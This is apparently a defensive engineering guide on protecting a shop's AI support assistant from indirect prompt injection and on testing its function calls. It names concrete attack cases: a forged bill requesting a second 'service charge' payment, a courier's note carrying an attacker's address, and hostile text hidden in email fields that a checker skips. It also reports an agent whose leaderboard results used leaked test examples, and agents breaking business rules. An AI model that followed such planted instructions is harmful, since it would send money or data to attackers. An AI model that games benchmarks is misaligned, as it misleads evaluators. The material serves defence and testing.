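IntentFlow's matching rule accepts any substring of the request, so if the user writes `manager@company.com`, it also accepts `ager@company.com`. The orchestrator should compare complete addresses instead.

A second language model, rather than fixed rules, can compare the call with the request. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that doesn't see raw outside content. It checks whether the function suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's goal and whether arguments such as the recipient match what the user named. If a check fails, the second model explains the problem and the agent gets one chance to revise the call. The attack success rate fell to 0.65%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only 1.45% on average. This approach needs no contracts, but it depends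 on a model's judgement, and the revised call runs unchecked. A shop should at least check the revised call before it moves money.

### Requests that leave the value open

Some requests rely on outside content to supply a value. If the user asks the assistant to pay their latest electricity bill, PACT would normally reject the account number because it is the payment's target and comes from an external source, and IntentFlow would find no matching account in the request.

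Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARGUS* that existing benchmarks contain no such tasks and so make defences look better than they are. This isn't quite true of AgentDojo, which includes the bill-paying task above. Costa and colleagues classified more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as requiring the agent to read data before choosing its next action. But AgentDojo's standard attacks are mostly generic commands, whereas Weng and colleagues wrote attacks that fit the document around them, such as a note on the bill requesting a second payment as a "service charge".

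*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes that outside information may fill in details of something the user authorised but may not add to it. If a user asks the assistant to find a report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the report's file name but not a second recipient. Likewise, the bill may supply an account number for one payment, but the service charge is a second payment that the user did not authorise.

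ARGUS records which pieces of text led to each proposed action. It marks suspicious passages, then checks whether the remaining text is enough to support the action and whether the action stays within the original request. On Weng and colleagues' 320 attacks, ARGUS reduced the success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, while the agent still completed 87.5% of ordinary tasks.

A completely forged bill is harder to catch. The user asked for the bill to be paid but didn't give an account number, and the only one in the document is the attacker's, so nothing else in the document contradicts it. The orchestrator needs to check the number against outside evidence, such as the account the user paid last month, or ask the user.

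### Asking a person and executing what they approved

Asking the user about unclear cases can let through many legitimate calls that a strict rule would block. Ameur and colleagues tested this on requests to send queries to online services, where IntentFlow often couldn't match the service's name to an address. Of 30 ordinary requests, 14 succeeded when IntentFlow blocked every unclear case, and 28 succeeded when it asked the user about them. Neither version let any of 30 attacks through.

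These results assume the user always answers correctly. In the test with 50 trusted but unauthorised values, the version of IntentFlow that consults the user asked about 40 of them, and the researchers counted all 40 as blocked. But a user in a hurry could easily approve an address like `legal-team@company.com`, which looks legitimate and belongs to their own company. If users wrongly approved one in five of these requests, eight attacks would succeed, or 16% of the 50. Ameur and colleagues didn't study how tired or deceived users would respond.

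Such questions can be rare. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, and having a human review the initial rules and those changes reduced the attack success rate to zero. The question can also include the argument's source, as in "Send to claims@parcel-help.example? This address came from the courier's note", which gives a customer more information than the address alone.

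The approval should cover only the call that the user saw. Otherwise, a bug or an attacker could change the recipient between the approval and the sending of the email. IntentFlow guards against this kind of change with a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the data does. It computes the hash when it allows a call and again immediately before running it, and refuses to continue if the two differ. The shop could do the same when a customer approves a call:

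```python
def fingerprint(call):
    text = json.dumps([call.name, call.args], sort_keys=True)
    return sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

approved = fingerprint(call)          # when the customer agrees

if fingerprint(call) != approved:     # just before execution
    raise CallError("The call changed after approval.")
```

`sort_keys` puts the arguments in a fixed order, so the same call always produces the same hash. The orchestrator has to store `approved` where the model can't change it. It should also delete the approval after one use, because a second, identical refund would have the same hash.

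A hash protects only the values it includes. If the customer approves an email to `warehouse` and the program looks up the address afterwards, somebody could change the address without changing the hash. The same applies to a file name if the file's contents can change, or to a FIDES variable such as `#summary_0`. The orchestrator should replace each of these references with the actual address or text before it shows the call to the customer, and compute the hash from that version.

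## Testing the interface with and without an attacker

Suppose a customer has bought a kettle and a toaster in separate orders and asks for a refund on the toaster, but the model proposes one for the kettle. The call fits the schema, the customer owns both orders, and both order numbers came from the shop's database. No attacker was involved, and most of the checks described so far would let the refund through. To find such mistakes, a developer has to run the assistant on conversations whose correct outcome is known. Running the same conversations again with hostile text added shows how much an attacker can change the outcomes.

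### Ordinary errors

Without an attacker, a function call can go wrong in several ways:

| Error | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | The customer asks where a parcel is, and the model proposes a refund | Call `get_order` |
| Guessed argument | The customer gives no order number, and the model makes one up | Ask for the number |
| Missing argument | The customer explains that the kettle is cracked, and the model leaves the refund reason empty | Fill in the reason |
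| Stale value | The customer corrects A1042 to A1043, and the model still uses A1042 | Use A1043 |
| Unneeded call | The customer says thank you, and the model looks up the order again | Reply without a call |

An unneeded lookup takes another pass through the model, and in the shop's case it also brings the courier's note into the conversation. A test that records only whether the task succeeded will miss the extra lookup. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) introduces TAE-Bench, a benchmark that examines how agents gather evidence and organise their calls, because success rates don't show differences in either.

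*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) contains 109 conversations that people wrote to include difficult requests. In 11 of them the customer leaves out a required detail, in seven the customer corrects an earlier request, and in 15 the customer wants something that none of the functions can do. One customer asks for a flight to Naples, sees a list of flights to Italy, and says they meant Naples, Florida. The airport code already in the conversation is now wrong, but a call that reused it would still pass any schema check.

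The best model in that test, Amazon's Nova Pro, scored 40.01% according to the paper's abstract and 40.91% according to its results table. All the models tested are now old, so the score is only of historical interest, but the scoring methods are still useful.

### Scoring against a reference call

One method is to store a conversation up to the point where a call is due, together with the call the model should make. The test program then compares the two:

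```python
def matches_reference(call, reference):
    if call is None or reference is None:      # None means "no call"
        return call is reference
    return (call.name == reference.name
            and call.args.keys() == reference.args.keys()
            and all(same(key, call.args[key], value)
                    for key, value in reference.args.items()))
```

A reference of `None` covers the cases where the model should answer, ask a question or decline instead of calling anything.

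*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea on a large scale. Its checker parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structure with the function's name at the top and its parameters and values below. Comparing trees doesn't require running the functions, so the benchmark can cover thousands of them. It includes single calls, parallel calls, requests for which the model should abstain, and multi-step tasks in which earlier calls change the situation. The leading models did well on single calls but had trouble with long conversations and remembering context.

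The `same` function in the code above should compare authority-bearing arguments exactly and use a looser comparison only for prose. Two good emails rarely use identical words, so an exact comparison would fail most of them. Alkhouli and colleagues used a separate model to score how closely each piece of text agreed with the reference. That suits the body of an email but not an order ID, because A1024 and A1042 are nearly the same text but refer to different orders.

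To detect guessed values, Alkhouli and colleagues had GPT-4o mini list any argument that the conversation didn't support. The shop can instead check an order number with ordinary code that searches for it in the customer's messages and the earlier results.

Scoring a model against one reference call can be too strict. If the customer gives no order number, the model might ask for it or look up the customer's recent orders, and either could be right. CONFETTI also replaces the model's earlier turns with correct ones before each test. This isolates each decision, but the model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

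### Scoring the final state

The alternative is to let the assistant finish the task and then inspect what has changed, as τ-bench ("tau-bench") does. The AI company Sierra launched it in June 2024 to measure whether a model can reliably help somebody complete a task. A language model plays the customer, while the assistant has a set of functions, a database and a written company policy. At the end, code compares the database with the state it should be in.

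For the shop, a snapshot should include sent emails as well as the database:

```python
def passed(before, after, expected):
    return changes(before, after) == expected
```

After the toaster conversation, `expected` would contain one refund for the toaster and one confirmation email. The assistant may reach that result in any way. Because the comparison is exact, a second email or an extra refund fails the test.

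Comparing the two snapshots can't detect errors that leave the shop's database unchanged. The assistant might open another customer's order, send private details to an outside website as part of a web address, or look up the right order and then tell the customer the wrong date. To catch these errors, the test also needs the log of calls and the final reply.

Alkhouli and colleagues warn that a simulated customer's mistakes can obscure how well the assistant performed, so a developer should read some of the failed conversations before attributing the failures to the assistant.

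### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the original τ-bench from 2024 had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. τ²-bench followed in 2025 with telephone support tasks in which the customer also has to do something, such as change a phone setting. τ³-bench, which Sierra released on 18 March 2026, added voice conversations, corrections to earlier tasks, and a banking test in which the assistant has to find the rules in about 700 documents.

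Independent testers publish current scores for several of these tests. Artificial Analysis runs two of them, the *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* and the *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many model providers, reports airline results in *τ²-Bench*. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, a newer test of office work, comes from the automation company Zapier.

| Benchmark | Best score | Model | Date |
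|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | 99.1% | JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 | November 2026 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 | 20 November 2026 |
| τ³-bench, banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | 1 December 2026 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 79.3% | Gemini 4 Neon | 29 November 2026 |

BFCL isn't among the roughly 40 evaluations that Artificial Analysis lists, which suggests that testers have moved on from single calls to whole tasks.

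The telecom test can no longer separate good models from better ones. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) had already found that the telecom tasks were losing their difficulty much faster than the airline tasks, probably because they follow standard procedures. The airline score of 80.0% isn't necessarily the limit of current technology, because OpenRouter runs that test to compare the providers that serve a model, not to find the most capable model.

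A high score may also overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generated new tasks for the same airline, retail and telecom settings. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.82 to 0.94 on nearly all the existing tasks but only 0.28 to 0.61 on the new ones. Across 11 pairings of an assistant with a simulated customer, the relative drop ranged from 5% to 80%. Leaked test examples can also inflate scores. According to Princeton University's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline*, its maintainers removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

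In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, whose 657 tasks are private. An agent gets partial credit for the objectives it completes, but breaking any of a task's business rules reduces its score for that task to zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% at the time, but completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of tasks. Gemini 4 Neon, the current leader, completes 94% of objectives if violations are ignored, and counting them lowers its score by about 15 points.

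Every model that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on in July broke rules, from 0.46 times per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. Some older, smaller models have since recorded no violations, presumably because they complete too little work to break any rules. A violation count therefore means little without a measure of how much work the model completed.

These benchmarks can help a shop shortlist models, but they don't test whether `get_order` has a clear description or whether the shop's refund rules work. The shop still needs tests built from its own functions and conversations to check those.

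### How small errors add up

If each call is right 98% of the time and a task needs 20 calls, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To complete 95% of such tasks, the assistant would need to get 99.74% of its calls right.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the assistant never recovers from one. A clear error message lets the model correct a mistyped order number, which raises the true figure. A stale value can lower it, because the model may copy the wrong number into every later call. Moving routine sequences into code helps in either case by reducing the number of calls.

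An assistant should also give the same result when a different customer makes the same request. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* separate trials. The success rate averaged over single trials is pass@1. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by pass@1, so a ratio of 1 means that the agent is fully consistent.

Two assistants with the same pass@1 of 67% can have very different pass^3 scores. If one has a 67% chance of completing each task, it will complete only 0.67³ ≈ 30% of tasks in all three attempts. If the other always completes the same 67% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^3 is also 67%. The second assistant is much easier to improve because the developer can find the failing tasks and work on them.

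Results from CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, are closer to the second pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass@1 of 0.67 and a pass^3 of 0.58, a ratio of 0.87. Its weaknesses also depended on the type of task:

| Type of task | Claude Opus 4.6, pass^3 | GPT-5, pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Needed function or information is missing | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Request is ambiguous | 0.46 | 0.36 |

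Both models had more trouble when the assistant should have admitted it couldn't do something or resolved an ambiguity before acting, though newer models may do better. A test set with only clear, possible requests would not have revealed this problem.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Tests against an attacker can use the same conversations, with hostile text added to a courier's note, an email or a function description. The developer should score each run on both the function names and the arguments of the executed calls.

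A fixed attacker uses text written before the test, usually without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack after seeing the result of each attempt. Fixed attacks take little effort to run and allow a fair comparison between two versions of an assistant, but they mostly measure whether a defence stops attacks its designers could already read about.

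Published defences have performed much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Ameur and colleagues cite Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), who bypassed eight published defences against indirect prompt injection more than half the time. A low attack success rate in a defence's original paper is therefore weak evidence unless someone also tried to defeat that particular defence.

Some designers now run such tests themselves. Ameur and colleagues, knowing fully how IntentFlow works, wrote 42 attacks against it, and four succeeded. In all four, the hostile text or address was in a field such as an email's subject or body, which IntentFlow doesn't inspect for harmful content. They acknowledge that they had strengthened the system with these types of attack in mind, so the result is optimistic. Weng and colleagues report that ARGUS also held up against an attacker who knew its design. Independent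 tests of both defences would be more convincing.

An adaptive attacker can be a person or a model. OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find successful attacks, in its tests of GPT-5.6. A small team can start by asking a colleague who knows the defences to try to get past them, and recording how many attempts each success took.

An average attack success rate can hide a weak point that an adaptive attacker would find. Weng and colleagues sort their attacks into eight types, such as planting a value in a valid call or inventing a condition that the agent must satisfy. They report the highest success rate for any one type alongside the average. IntentFlow's average is 12.0%, but the rate is 75% for attacks on content and other data fields.

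### How well current models resist injection

AI companies publish many of their injection tests in system cards, documents that describe a model's capabilities and risks. The security company Gray Swan also runs a widely used external benchmark. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on that benchmark.

The table's figures for the oldest and newest Claude models come from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, those for Claude Mythos 5 and the related Fable 5 from Digital Applied (2026), and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models from TechRepublic.

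| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario |
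| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they use different attacks and different numbers of attempts. Some comparisons within a single test are sound, though. On Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5.

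Opus 4.6 stopped every attack in a restricted coding environment, but most attacks eventually succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Because a result from one setting may not hold in another, a shop should look for results from a setting like its own. For a support assistant, that means a setting where the model reads emails and records and then calls functions.

It should also find out whether a reported attack success rate is per attempt or per scenario. At 0.41% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, the protection is far stronger.

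### Trained resistance or checks outside the model

The best reason to rely on the model's training is that it can cover what argument checks miss, such as a phishing message in an email's body or an unwanted call to `submit_refund()`. Training also requires no contracts or lists of permitted values, and it doesn't block a customer who wants an email sent to a sister. It has improved quickly and may well be enough for a function that only looks up public delivery times.

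The argument for outside checks is that their protection doesn't weaken when an attacker keeps trying. If `send_email` can reach only the customer and the warehouse, a planted instruction to email anyone else fails on the thousandth attempt for the same reason as on the first. The developer can read the code that enforces this limit and be sure it will still work with another model. By contrast, trained resistance has to be measured again for each new model and setting. According to The Decoder's report on Opus 5, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

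Outside checks also catch some mistakes that no attacker caused. An order number the model miscopied fails the ownership check just as one planted by an attacker would.

In a live test, Ameur and colleagues measured the model's own resistance to attack separately from the protection added by IntentFlow, a check outside the model. They gave GPT-4o mini 110 tasks whose documents contained an attack. The model proposed a call with the attacker's value in 17 of them, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. Sixteen of the 17 came from one style of attack, which put the instruction and the value in different documents and worked on the model in 72.7% of cases. Three of the other four styles never worked. Without IntentFlow, safety would have depended on which style the attacker chose.

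A shop should therefore put outside checks on any call that can move money or private data, and rely on the model's training mainly for what those checks can't test, such as the wording of a message. It should also choose a model that resists attacks, because the checks then have fewer attacks to catch.

### How to read a zero

A test in which no attack succeeded doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true rate of 10%, for example, 20 attempts would all fail about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

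A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Ameur and colleagues use 95% Wilson intervals, a standard type that still works when the count is zero. In that case, the upper bound is simple to calculate:

upper bound = 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

The number 3.84 is 1.96², where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence.

| Attacks, none successful | 95% upper bound |
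|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 110 | 3.4% |
| 134 | 2.8% |
| 381 | 1.0% |
| 765 | 0.5% |

The first three rows match actual results for IntentFlow. None of the 20 attacks in a small test adapted from AgentDojo succeeded, nor did any of the 110 in the live test or the 134 on authority-bearing arguments in the main benchmark. Claude Opus 5's 0% attack success rate has an upper bound of 2.9% if each of its 129 browser scenarios counts as one trial.

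Even the 0.5% success rate in the last row is a risk if an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 200 independent tries is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. In the Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt. If attempts were independent, the rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks seem to succeed early in some scenarios and never in others. The calculation is still useful as a warning, but it can greatly overstate the danger of many similar attempts.

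The same problem affects the upper bound. Running one courier's note 381 times produces 381 results but tests only one attack, so the 1.0% bound would apply only to that note. To support a broader conclusion, the attacks have to differ from one another and resemble those the shop expects. No formula covers an adaptive attacker who finds a method the test didn't include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

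A test may also show zero successful attacks because the test itself is faulty. Ameur and colleagues had to discard an early version of their live test because a bug showed the model only the first few documents. The model almost never saw the planted value, which would have made the result look excellent. A developer should confirm from the logs that the hostile text reached the model, and run the attacks once with the checks outside the model switched off. If every attack still fails, the result reflects the model's behavior and doesn't show whether the checks work.

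For the same reason, the live test gives only limited evidence about IntentFlow, which had 17 bad calls to block rather than 110. It blocked all 17, but the 95% lower bound on its block rate is 81.6%, so its true miss rate could be as high as 18.4%. If the model were more susceptible to attacks, more bad calls might get through.

### An acceptance checklist

Before releasing the assistant, the developer needs to know how many attacks the defences stop and how many ordinary tasks the assistant can still complete. In the 20-attack test adapted from AgentDojo, IntentFlow blocked every attack but completed only 15 of 20 ordinary tasks. Weng and colleagues calculate a single score by multiplying the share of attacks that fail by the share of ordinary tasks that succeed. For ARGUS this gives 0.962 × 0.875 = 0.84. But a defence that stopped every attack and completed 84% of ordinary tasks would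 get the same score. The two aren't equally good for a function that issues refunds, so it's better to set separate limits for attacks and ordinary tasks.

The thresholds below are suggestions for a small shop. A bank would need stricter ones.

| Area | Test | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calls | For each function, run conversations that could produce each error in the first table, three times each | Every authority-bearing argument matches the reference exactly |
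| Correct calls | Include requests that are ambiguous, impossible or need no function | The assistant asks, declines or answers without making a call up |
| Correct calls | Compare the database and sent emails before and after each task | The expected changes occur in all three runs, and nothing else changes |
| Attacked calls | Plant at least 400 varied attacks across every source the model reads | No unauthorised call runs, which gives an upper bound just under 1% |
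| Attacked calls | Report results for each type of attack and each source | No type succeeds, even if the average is low |
| Attacked calls | Switch the outside checks off, then inspect the logs | The hostile text reached the model, and the checks had bad calls to block |
| Attacked calls | Let somebody who knows the defences revise their attacks for a fixed time | Any success leads to a fix and a new test |
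| Benign task success | Run at least 100 ordinary tasks with the defences on and off | At least 95% succeed with them on, with a loss of no more than three points |
| Benign task success | Run the same tasks with an attack present | The customer's own request still succeeds in most cases |
| All areas | Repeat the tests after any change to the model, a function description or a connected server | The results still meet every limit |
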